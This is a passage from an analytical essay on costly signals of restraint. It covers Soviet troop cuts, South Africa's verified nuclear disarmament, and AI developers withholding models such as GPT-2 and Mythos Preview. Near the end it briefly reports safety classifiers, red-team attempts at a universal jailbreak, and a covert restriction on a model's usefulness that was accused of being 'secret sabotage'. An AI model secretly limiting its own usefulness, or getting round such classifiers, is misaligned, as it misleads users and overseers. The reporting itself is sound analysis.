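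The National Security Archive blames the pause for losing at least a year of dramatic arms reductions, and Chernyaev titled his chapter on the period "The Lost Year". Both judgments draw on Soviet records that Bush could not read in 1989. The records show that Gorbachev planned the speech to end the Cold War. He called it "Fulton in reverse", a reference to Winston Churchill's 1946 "Iron Curtain" speech in Fulton, Missouri.

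The same records show that he hid information the West would have wanted. In November 1988 he told the Politburo, the party's top committee, that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States did, and that publishing the figures would ruin the new foreign policy. When colleagues suggested in late December that they announce the size of the reductions, he objected that this would show Soviet citizens how large the defense budget was, which would weaken the propaganda effect of his speech. An American spy at these meetings could have accurately reported both that Gorbachev meant to disarm and that he was managing how the public saw the cuts.

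### Counting the tanks

By autumn 1989 American intelligence could compare the speech with what the Soviet army had done. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) used information available on September 1, when the two-year program was almost halfway through.

| Soviet forces | Promised cut | Cut by September 1, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Tank divisions in Eastern Europe | 6 | 3 |
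| Tanks in Eastern Europe | 5,300 | up to 2,800 |
| Tanks, Atlantic to the Urals | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Artillery, Atlantic to the Urals | 8,500 | 1,400 |
| Combat aircraft, Atlantic to the Urals | 800 | 530 |

Moscow had added some tanks from Poland to its promised withdrawals from Eastern Europe, raising the total from 5,000 to 5,300. More tanks had left Eastern Europe than had been removed from the wider zone because most of the withdrawn tanks were still in units or at bases in the Soviet Union.

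Soviet officials had said otherwise. In January 1989 Akhromeyev announced that Moscow would destroy all 5,000 tanks leaving Eastern Europe. In May his successor, Mikhail Moiseyev, reserved the option to keep them, and in July the defense minister said that some were replacing older tanks in units at home. Officials had also said that the six divisions would leave whole, but the army left most of their artillery and troop carriers behind to strengthen the divisions that stayed. Artillery battalions in those divisions were growing from 18 guns to 24.

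American analysts noticed that Soviet officials had added most of these broken promises after Gorbachev's speech. The analysts wrote that the army was doing roughly what they would have expected from the speech alone. By trying to make a good offer sound better, the officials had made the government look as if it was cheating even though it was carrying out Gorbachev's original commitments.

The analysts concluded that the withdrawal was real and would reduce the army's ability to attack. The Soviet force in Eastern Europe would shrink from 30 divisions to 24 and lose half its tanks, and even a large addition of infantry would not make up for these losses. The remaining force could still mount smaller offensives, but a deep attack on NATO would first require a "massive and lengthy mobilization". That would give Western governments more warning if Soviet policy changed, so they could act on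 the cuts without being certain of Gorbachev's motives.

In the memorandum, analysts thought Gorbachev wanted to make the West feel safer, get NATO to relax its defense efforts, reach a treaty on conventional forces and save money. None of these aims required a change of heart. The analysts expected him to keep his word because the West would quickly discover any cheating and he would then lose the larger gains he was seeking. Their findings supported officials who believed he was committed to real change, but their warning that he was building a smaller, more modern army made those who wanted to cut American defense more cautious.

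### The army stays in its barracks

A noncommunist had become prime minister of Poland in late August. In the four months after the analysts' cutoff date, communist rule also collapsed in Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania, and the Soviet army did not intervene to save it.

The dates help separate the effect of the troop cuts from that of this inaction. American analysts had accepted the cuts as genuine before most of the governments fell, so the collapse cannot explain that judgment. But Bowen finds that Bush began to revise his assessment of Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev off Malta in early December 1989, about three weeks after the Berlin Wall opened. The conversation may also have influenced him, although Bowen finds only limited evidence that personal contact changed how American officials interpreted the troop cuts.

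Gorbachev's decision not to use force to hold the Soviet alliance together was much stronger evidence than his troop cuts. About 500,000 Soviet troops were in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary when he spoke at the UN, and the full program would have removed only a tenth of them. Moscow could still have intervened, as it had in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. A Soviet leader who cut tanks to lull NATO would still have wanted to keep the alliance they protected. By letting it go, Gorbachev also acted on his earlier statements about freedom of choice, which had required no sacrifice until then.

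Letting the communist governments fall was also harder to undo than withdrawing troops. The tanks could have returned to East Germany by train within weeks, but restoring communist rule in Prague or Warsaw would have taken an invasion. The two steps were probably connected. The speech and the departing tanks gave Eastern Europeans reason to think that Moscow would not rescue their governments, and this may have encouraged them to act.

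### Was the price high enough?

Kydd uses these events as the main historical test of his model. He argues that Gorbachev won the trust of American leaders only when he took steps that an expansionist Soviet Union would have lost too much by taking. These included leaving Afghanistan, which the Soviet army had invaded in 1979, and pulling back from Eastern Europe. With each step, the Soviet Union gave up either territory it controlled or the forces it would have needed to take more.

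The sequence fits his argument. Officials in Washington learned little from the test moratorium and more from the troop cuts, and they changed their minds about Soviet aims after Moscow let its allies go. But belief would also have grown in this order if they had needed a lot of evidence, regardless of how much Moscow gave up to provide each piece, or if a poorer Soviet Union had come to seem less dangerous. The political scientist William Wohlforth, whom Bowen quotes, was struck that Gorbachev had to make so many unprecedented gestures to reduce American uncertainty, when the Americans had to make so few to reduce his.

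Kydd's conclusion also applies only to what the steps could reveal. They were good evidence that Moscow no longer planned to conquer or hold territory in Europe, but not that it was honest in general, since Biopreparat was still secretly developing germ weapons.

Bowen objects that cost alone cannot explain why officials believe some costly signals and not others. For example, Khrushchev's troop cuts were far larger than Gorbachev's but changed few minds in Washington.

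### Khrushchev's larger cuts

Nikita Khrushchev announced four reductions: 640,000 troops in August 1955, 1.2 million in May 1956, 300,000 in January 1958 and another 1.2 million in January 1960. Together they were more than six times as large as Gorbachev's cut. Bowen considers them sincere. Khrushchev thought that nuclear weapons had made huge armies unnecessary, wanted the money and labor for the civilian economy, and hoped to weaken the case for Western rearmament.

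In 1956 Washington could not tell how much Khrushchev was giving up because Moscow had never published the size of its forces. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, complained that the Soviets would not disclose the net effect of their first cut either. His doubts were justified. Khrushchev later gave the army's 1955 strength as about 5.8 million, but the authorized figure in Soviet documents was 4.8 million, and the army had begun to shrink soon after Stalin died in 1953. By 1988 the two sides agreed more closely on the numbers, and American analysts could follow individual divisions as they left.

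Eisenhower also thought an aggressive Soviet Union would have made the same cut. The United States had shrunk its army after the Korean War and relied more on nuclear weapons, and he said the Soviets were only imitating this policy. Dulles, his secretary of state, believed that Moscow needed the men for factories and farms. He added that a government could discharge millions of trained soldiers and call them back whenever it had weapons for them. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in November 1956 then made the promises of peaceful intent harder to believe.

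The cut of 1960 came closer to succeeding. It included 250,000 officers, and American officials could see that Khrushchev was taking on his own military. The CIA director, Allen Dulles, largely accepted the figures, and over the next year American intelligence watched the army shrink from about 175 divisions to about 140. Yet Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, wrote in April 1960 that he saw no fundamental change in the threat to Berlin, from which Khrushchev had tried to expel Western troops in 1958. Officials believed the cut was real but did not change their view of Khrushchev, and Bush's advisers at first reacted the same way to Gorbachev's cuts in 1989. Bowen's theory of political risk therefore better explains why officials accepted that a cut was real than why they came to trust the government making it.

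Khrushchev gave both an innocent and a threatening explanation for his troop cuts. Time's *Russia with Epaulets Off* recounted that he had created a separate missile force a month before the speech, and that he boasted the Soviet missile lead was so great that the country could safely disarm. He was replacing soldiers with missiles, and a hostile leader who shared his faith in missiles would have done the same. Gorbachev had already agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, so the West had less reason to suspect that he was replacing one threat with another.

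In July 1961 Khrushchev suspended the reductions, saying the Western military buildup over Berlin had forced him to, according to Real Time 1960s' *Tough Talk from Khrushchev*. He ended his nuclear test moratorium the same summer. Soviet officers remembered the cuts as a mistake, and Tretyak used them as his example when he attacked the idea of unilateral reductions in 1988.

### The exchange of autumn 1991

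Two years after Malta, both sides adopted restraints much faster. On September 27, 1991, Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked for a Soviet reply but did not make these steps conditional on one. Gorbachev answered on October 5 with similar measures for Soviet nuclear artillery, short-range missiles, ships and bombers. The two announcements, and further ones in early 1992, became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

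Bush gave up weapons of little remaining use to make it easier for Gorbachev to secure and destroy his own. Neither man was trying to prove that he was peaceful. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, and American short-range missiles in Germany could now reach little except Germany itself and countries that Washington wanted as friends. Hard-liners had just tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and American officials worried about who would control thousands of small warheads if the Soviet Union broke up.

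Bush's offer was therefore weak evidence of sincerity, since a hostile United States might also have made it. Gorbachev matched it within eight days because both governments wanted the weapons gone and the events of the previous three years had already built enough trust. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which the two presidents had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

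The National Security Archive argues that Bush could have ordered the tactical withdrawals at the start of his presidency. The case for doing so was weaker then, because the Warsaw Pact still existed and Bush's advisers were still unsure of Gorbachev. Even in 1991, moving quickly meant going without inspections, so each government had to take the other's word about what happened to its warheads.

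## How did South Africa prove that it had given up its nuclear weapons?

By autumn 1991, South Africa had secretly finished removing the uranium from its nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the arsenal on March 24, 1993, and invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are keeping nuclear material out of weapons, to confirm that it was gone. South Africa had already taken its six bombs apart and shredded most of the documents, so the inspectors had to work out from what was left whether it was hiding any more bombs.

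### From the first bomb to the disclosure

South Africa's white minority government approved secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for mining, and turned it into a weapons program in 1974. It feared Soviet influence in the region, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975. It completed its first device in 1979. By late 1989 it had six, plus the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh.

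Each device held about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to a history from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and South Africa's weapons needed at least 80%. The government planned to reveal the bombs privately to Western powers in a crisis, and to test one if necessary, so that those powers would come to its aid.

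De Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to give up the weapons. The dates below come mainly from the chronology in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

| Date | What South Africa did | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | Decided to end the weapons program | Nothing |
| February 1990 | Ordered the destruction of all the devices and closed the plant that had made their uranium | The plant's closure |
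| July 10, 1991 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to make nuclear weapons | The promise |
| September 6, 1991 | Returned the last of the weapons uranium to its civilian nuclear agency | Nothing |
| October 30, 1991 | Gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material | A large stock of weapon-grade uranium, with no explanation |
| March 17–23, 1993 | Destroyed most of the program's documents | Nothing |
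| March 24, 1993 | Disclosed the program | The disclosure |

One IAEA statement repeats de Klerk's claim that South Africa destroyed its weapons before it joined the treaty. The dates do not quite support this claim, because the state arms company, Armscor, still held some of the uranium for another eight weeks.

### What the secrecy cost

The government at first planned never to admit that it had built the bombs. The book chapter *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* quotes the plan from an official letter of November 1989. Inspectors' sensitive equipment would detect traces of weapon-grade uranium even after three years of cleaning, so South Africa would admit enriching the uranium but deny making weapons. At Circle, the bomb factory, workers removed walls and dug up the concrete floor to make the denial plausible.

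The dismantling could not reassure anyone while it was secret. Other countries knew about the treaty, but the inventory soon undermined that reassurance because the IAEA's inspectors suspected that its hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium had come from a weapons program. The treaty did not require South Africa to explain its past, and the inspectors did not press it to. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," recalled Waldo Stumpf, the former head of the Atomic Energy Corporation, the civilian nuclear agency.

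Reports of the stockpile leaked to the press, and in late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule, alleged that the government might have hidden some of the uranium. In his *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), de Klerk complained that such allegations were becoming a campaign. He added that some countries also doubted the IAEA's methods, since Iraq had run a secret weapons program while under its inspection.

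Iraq was also the reason South African officials gave for the delay. After the 1991 Gulf War, they had watched inspectors blow up Iraqi buildings and equipment, and they feared that the world would treat their country as a second nuclear outlaw. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley 2020), by an American weapons engineer on the IAEA's team, reports that South Africa removed the uranium from its weapons but stored them otherwise intact until 1993, in case it wanted to restart the program. The officials' fear was understandable, but if Kelley's dates are right, the delay meant that South Africa missed a chance to show inspectors whole bombs, minus their uranium, for more than a year after it joined the treaty. The Institute for Science and International Security dates the start of the destruction to 1992. Either way, South Africa had not fully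 committed itself to disarmament while it was keeping the bomb casings in case it changed its mind.

The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a top secret brief dated the day after de Klerk's speech, described the disclosure as an apparent "good-faith effort to come clean". It also said that press reports and outside scrutiny had probably forced him to disclose the program, and that his admission alone was unlikely to end the controversy. A government that was still hiding something might also confess to whatever others had nearly uncovered. The same speech in 1991, before the leaks, would have been better evidence of openness.

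### Accounting for the uranium

Enriching the uranium is the hardest part of building a bomb like South Africa's. If inspectors could establish how much enriched uranium the country had produced, and then find all of it, they would know that none was left for a hidden weapon. They began this work in November 1991 and had made 22 trips by September 1993.

They started with a balance of uranium-235. An enrichment plant concentrates this isotope but does not create it, so all the uranium-235 that enters in natural uranium must end up in the enriched product, the depleted uranium, or waste. Small errors matter because the quantities are so large. Suppose a plant makes 400 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, close to what South Africa produced, and records a concentration of 0.3% uranium-235 in its depleted uranium. At that concentration, it would need about 87 metric tons of natural uranium and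 leave nearly as much depleted uranium, containing about 260 kilograms of uranium-235. If the true concentration is 0.24%, about 52 kilograms of uranium-235 are missing from the balance, roughly the amount in one South African bomb.

South Africa had never formally checked the accuracy of its depleted uranium measurements. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* recounts that in 1992 the inspectors' totals did not add up at either of the country's two enrichment plants. The inspectors reviewed the operating history of the pilot plant, which had made the weapons uranium, and reduced the discrepancy there to an amount that normal uncertainty in such records could explain.

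The inspectors then asked whether the pilot plant could have made more than South Africa had declared. They read thousands of records of when the plant ran and when it was shut down, and technical reports on the chemical losses peculiar to its process. South Africa handed over copies of several thousand records with samples of the originals, which would have made forgery harder. The inspectors concluded that the plant's capacity was consistent with the declared amount.

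Finally, the inspectors compared the accounts of Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had recorded each transfer of highly enriched uranium between them. The inspectors concluded that Armscor had returned all the uranium it had received for weapons.

### Checking the bombs, the people and the places

After the disclosure, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the team, which made three longer visits between April and August 1993. The team examined log books that described how workers had built each device, compared them with handwritten lists from the dismantling, and matched the identification numbers on surviving parts. De Klerk had told parliament that an independent auditor, the physicist Wynand Mouton, had made sure all the hardware and design information was destroyed. According to Kelley, Mouton mostly watched over the uranium, while the destruction of everything else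 was haphazard. This helped the inspectors because it left them parts to compare with the records. South Africa had also kept the manufacturing documents for each device to show outsiders that the program had existed.

Interviews with staff filled some of the gaps, but the IAEA's statute forbids it from spreading weapon designs. Kelley was its only employee with the necessary clearance, so he conducted every interview in which South Africans revealed design details. A Russian contractor helped during the June visit. Kelley gave the IAEA's director general a summary without the designs. His investigation of the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field. Other governments had to rely largely on his judgment.

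South Africa gave the inspectors a standing invitation to any site connected with the program. It considered requests to visit other places case by case and granted all of them. Even before the disclosure, inspectors had asked to see Building 5000, where scientists had tested a bomb's uranium core, because Western intelligence agencies had told them about it. South African officials could not be sure what else foreign agencies had passed on, so leaving a site off their list would have been risky.

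South Africa had dug two deep shafts in the Kalahari Desert for underground nuclear tests. In late July 1993 workers filled them with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete while inspectors watched. The two sides had agreed to consider a shaft useless once reopening it would be harder or more expensive than building a new one.

South Africa excluded two subjects from the inspections: its foreign suppliers and the military systems that might have delivered the bombs. Excluding the suppliers protected people and companies that had broken international sanctions. It also kept the inspectors from investigating de Klerk's statement that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country. According to Kelley's timeline, Israel supplied four containers of tritium, a gas that can increase a bomb's yield, in 1977. South African officials told the inspectors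 that they had not used the tritium in their weapons research.

### What the inspectors could and could not rule out

In September 1993 the IAEA reported that its findings were consistent with the program South Africa had declared. It had found "no indication" that any sensitive weapon components remained usable. This fell short of saying that none existed, and several gaps remained:

- South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium in its experimental devices, because officials had regarded it as ordinary metal.
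- It had no records of how it took apart its first device, which was built only for a demonstration test.
- The accounts for the second enrichment plant, designed to make reactor fuel, still did not balance.
- Much of the missing uranium-235 was probably in waste drums, whose contents South Africa had estimated from averages. Workers had to open and measure every drum.

The IAEA first formally concluded in its statement for 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. In the meantime, two journalists claimed in a 1995 book that South Africa had made 24 devices and that right-wing extremists might have some of them. President Nelson Mandela rejected the idea that the program had continued, according to South African History Online. The uranium accounts are better evidence against the claim than his assurance. Twenty-four bombs of the known design would have needed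 about 1,300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, more than three times what the pilot plant is thought to have produced. Even a more advanced design that used half as much per bomb would have required over 600 kilograms. The accounts could not have excluded one extra bomb so easily.

Nobody can now repeat the full investigation. The inspectors had recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining program records after three months, because documents that prove a bomb existed may also help someone build one. The IAEA then lost most of its own files from the visits. Some turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them. VERTIC (2021), a group that studies how to verify treaties, says South Africa provides the only practical experience of checking how much material an enrichment program had made outside international inspection.

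### Did the motive matter?

De Klerk told parliament that he gave up the weapons because the threat had receded. Cuba had agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its 50,000 troops from Angola, and the Cold War was ending. The timing fits his explanation, but the bombs had never been of much military use. According to Kelley, a safety defect left South Africa without a usable weapon from 1982 to 1988, while the war in Angola was going badly. The armed forces seemed reluctant to adopt the bombs and did not object when de Klerk scrapped them.

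Isolation gave de Klerk a stronger reason to act. Sanctions had hurt the economy, and Stumpf remembered him saying at the start of his presidency that he would end apartheid, South Africa's system of racial rule, and dismantle the arsenal to win back international respect. He needed to do both. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* cites the historian Robin Möser's finding that in December 1989 the American, British and Soviet governments could offer little in return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty while apartheid remained. President Bush lifted the main American sanctions on July 10, 1991, the day South Africa joined.

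The third explanation is that white leaders did not want a government led by the ANC to inherit nuclear weapons. The chapter treats this as a central motive. It would explain why they hurried to destroy the designs before the first democratic elections, though officials had little reason to put such a motive in writing. However, they left the next government a large stock of weapon-grade uranium under inspection. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001) draws on dozens of interviews with nuclear policymakers and finds partial support for explanations based on security, bureaucratic politics and international pressure. The predictions of these explanations overlap too much for this one case to decide between them.

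All of these motives were self-interested, so the dismantling was poor evidence that the apartheid government had become peaceful. But foreign governments mainly wanted to know whether any bombs were left and whether South Africa would build more. Self-interest was reassuring about future bombs, because any government that resumed the program would lose the trade and standing the country had just regained.

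Black South Africans had more reason to worry about the government's motive for disarming. Leaders who destroyed bombs to keep them from the ANC might also have hidden one for white extremists. CIA analysts noted that many Black South Africans might still fear that whites would use nuclear weapons against them in a race war. So they needed a complete count of the uranium more than any explanation from de Klerk.

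### Proving that something is gone

To prove that it had no nuclear weapons, South Africa had to account for everything from which a bomb could have been made, whereas showing inspectors one bomb would have been enough to prove that it had them. Even after a full accounting, a skeptic could suggest a place where nobody had looked.

Verification was manageable because every bomb needed a scarce material that came from a single plant. Anyone checking whether an AI developer has stopped training would want to find a similar bottleneck. The program was also small, with about 300 employees at its peak, and its managers had recorded uranium movements at Circle to a tenth of a gram. The government wanted the inspectors to succeed. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that inspectors in South Africa drove rental cars and chose their own hotels, whereas in Iraq they faced deception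 and relied on a quasi-military operation. His first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that a state should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analyzed it thoroughly.

The IAEA ended its special monitoring after revisiting the key sites in 2004. Cirincione (2004), an American nuclear analyst, still wrote that questions would remain until South Africa was completely transparent. Other governments nevertheless trusted the country enough to let it keep its highly enriched uranium, which it uses to make medical isotopes. In 2015 it still had about 185 pounds, according to the nonprofit NTI, enough for one bomb of the old design. South Africa could therefore rebuild a weapon faster than a country starting from nothing, though it would have to take uranium that inspectors monitor.

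South Africa also ended its chemical and biological weapons programs, but only the nuclear dismantling was internationally verified, according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*. Inspectors cannot account for germs the way they account for uranium, because germs multiply.

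## How were AI developers' decisions to withhold models received?

Some AI developers have presented their decisions to withhold models as restraint, and critics have often answered that calling a model "too dangerous to release" helps market it. A developer that withholds a model still has the finished model and can use, sell or publish it at any time. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its nuclear weapons and put the uranium under inspection.

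### GPT-2 comes out in stages

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued a user's text by predicting one word after another. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would not release the full version because people could use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as fake news articles and phishing emails. It instead published a technical paper and a smaller version with 117 million parameters.

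The company called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It also knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. In May it adopted the name "staged release" and put out a version with 345 million parameters. A version with 774 million followed in August and the full model in November. (OpenAI later restated the two smallest sizes as 124 and 355 million.)

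On programmers' forums, some commenters suspected OpenAI of deliberately confusing possible misuse with practical misuse. Parts of the announcement could feed that suspicion, including hand-picked samples of GPT-2's writing, a table of record test scores and an invitation to apply for jobs. Others accepted OpenAI's concern about misuse as sincere. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that researchers have to consider how people might misuse their models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but did not claim to know which side was right.

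By August OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. But some developers followed OpenAI's restraint. Hugging Face, which makes tools for language models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington both held back their largest models, although no agreement with OpenAI required it. This reciprocity lasted only a few months, and by November other organizations had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

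When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat, and that Middlebury Institute researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence about whether the original fear was justified, because the public had been able to use only the smaller versions. A Cornell survey helped OpenAI decide to release the full model. People rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so releasing it seemed to add little danger.

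### The chatbots that waited for ChatGPT

Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not offer it to the public. It said then that it was working to reduce risks such as bias and misleading answers. In August 2022 it let a limited number of people try LaMDA in a test app. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, Google executives gave their staff a more commercial reason for the caution, which was that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a public chatbot built on LaMDA.

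Anthropic also had a chatbot in 2022, but does not seem to have announced that year that it was withholding it. In March 2023, the month it launched Claude, it disclosed that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. Amodei later said on a podcast, as NDTV reported, that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once someone else had released a chatbot, Anthropic could release its own. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he thought "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

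In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the study that sorted costly signals into four kinds, CSET classed the revenue Anthropic lost through the delay as an installment cost, because the company gave up more the longer it waited and could not earn the money back. CSET contrasted the delay with OpenAI's approach in 2023, when it signaled caution by publishing a "system card" describing GPT-4's risks as it launched the model. A company that publishes a system card can still collect all the revenue from the launch.

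The argument is sound but incomplete, because the size of the sacrifice became clear only after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot. Anthropic may have thought in 2022 that it was giving up much less. If so, the eventual loss is weak evidence of how much it was willing to lose.

Few outsiders could have noticed the signal while Anthropic was sending it. Some commenters on AI safety forums suspect that OpenAI employees heard about Claude and hurried to release ChatGPT in response. If this speculation is right, the delay had the opposite of its intended effect on the one competitor that knew. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET study while on OpenAI's board, later said that its comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic enraged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By her account, he then lied to other board members to try to remove her. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment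 from Fortune (2024).

Others read too much into the delay. Several people who discussed the subject with Anthropic came away believing it would never release a model more capable than its competitors' best. By June 2026, Anthropic was advertising a new model as the state of the art on nearly every benchmark it had tested.

### Mythos Preview goes to selected users

That model came from Anthropic's best-known decision to withhold an AI system. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected other developers to have models with similar capabilities soon and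 wanted defenders to fix important software first.

Anthropic therefore gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic was selling the model only to selected organizations, some of which were its competitors.

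The programmer Simon Willison (2026) supported Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos on the day it was announced, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Gary Marcus quoted a skeptic in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit users recalled GPT-2 and asked whether this was more marketing.

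The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview and found a step up from earlier models, with significant improvement on simulated multi-stage attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). By May, however, third-party tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). A user quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a more modest change, saying Mythos could find more flaws with less detailed instructions.

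### Was the danger exaggerated?

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and distinguished two skills that much of the argument had treated as one. An attacker needs both to find a vulnerability (a weakness in a program) and to develop an exploit (a way to use that weakness, for instance to run their own code on someone else's computer).

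For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of it. Some earlier comparisons had shown the two models to be equal because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

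The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, recorded high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also funded a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which had been heavily audited and already scanned by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than those tools had.

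Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were not just hype, and that wide access would probably force software makers to patch flaws much faster. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but the evidence clearly supported only the second claim. Anthropic exaggerated somewhat, but it still had good reason for caution, because if older models could already find the flaws, a model that reliably turned them into working attacks was dangerous.

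On June 9, nine weeks after the restriction, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described one model under two names. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. Fable 5, for general use, had classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. The classifiers passed most questions on hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Paid testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards generally, though the AI Security Institute made progress toward one.

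Marcus mocked the reversal in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, writing that the world had not ended, Anthropic's valuation had leapt, and the model was suddenly safe enough to sell. The absence of a disaster is poor evidence against the restriction, which was meant to prevent one. The speed of the change is stronger evidence. But releasing the model with new safeguards was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards.

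Another of Fable 5's limits was harder to defend. Anthropic covertly restricted the model's usefulness for AI research and withdrew the policy within a day or so, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Whatever its reason, Anthropic stood to gain from the restriction because the people who build AI include its competitors. The restriction was also secret, so outsiders could not take it as a signal until it became known.

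### Why "too dangerous to release" is also an advertisement

A company that warns that its model is dangerous also tells customers that it is capable. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skills to its strength in programming and reasoning, and published the highest coding scores of any model alongside the warning. A bank that wants to modernize its software would see this as a reason to use the model. Restricting access also adds to the model's appeal, because organizations outside the program worry about what those inside it are learning.

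The publicity from withholding a model can be worth more than the cost that would otherwise make the signal credible. Suppose a company would lose $200 million in sales by holding a model back for two months, but the announcement would bring in $300 million through new customers and cheaper investment. A company that cares nothing for safety would also hold the model back, so an observer would learn nothing about the company's motives. The real figures for Mythos Preview are unknown. A funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and $100 million in credits is about 0.01% of that. The loss from general sales was not recorded, but both it and the possible gain were probably much larger than the credits.

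Anthropic may also have given up less than it appeared to by withholding Mythos Preview in April, because it may have lacked the computing power to serve the model widely. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research*, which relayed this theory, is a weak source, but Anthropic's own plans make the theory plausible. When it launched Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, it still intended to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks, until it had enough capacity.

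The marketing objection has limits, because exaggerating a weak model's abilities would have been risky. The AI Security Institute and more than 50 organizations could try Mythos Preview and contradict the claims, as curl's maintainer partly did. Their tests made the announcement good evidence of the model's capability, but could not settle why Anthropic had restricted it. Proof that the model was dangerous would also have made the announcement a stronger advertisement, and the reason for restraint would have disappeared if critics had shown the danger to be false.

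### Washington takes the warning literally

Governments wanted access to the model as soon as they heard of it. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials as they developed the approach.

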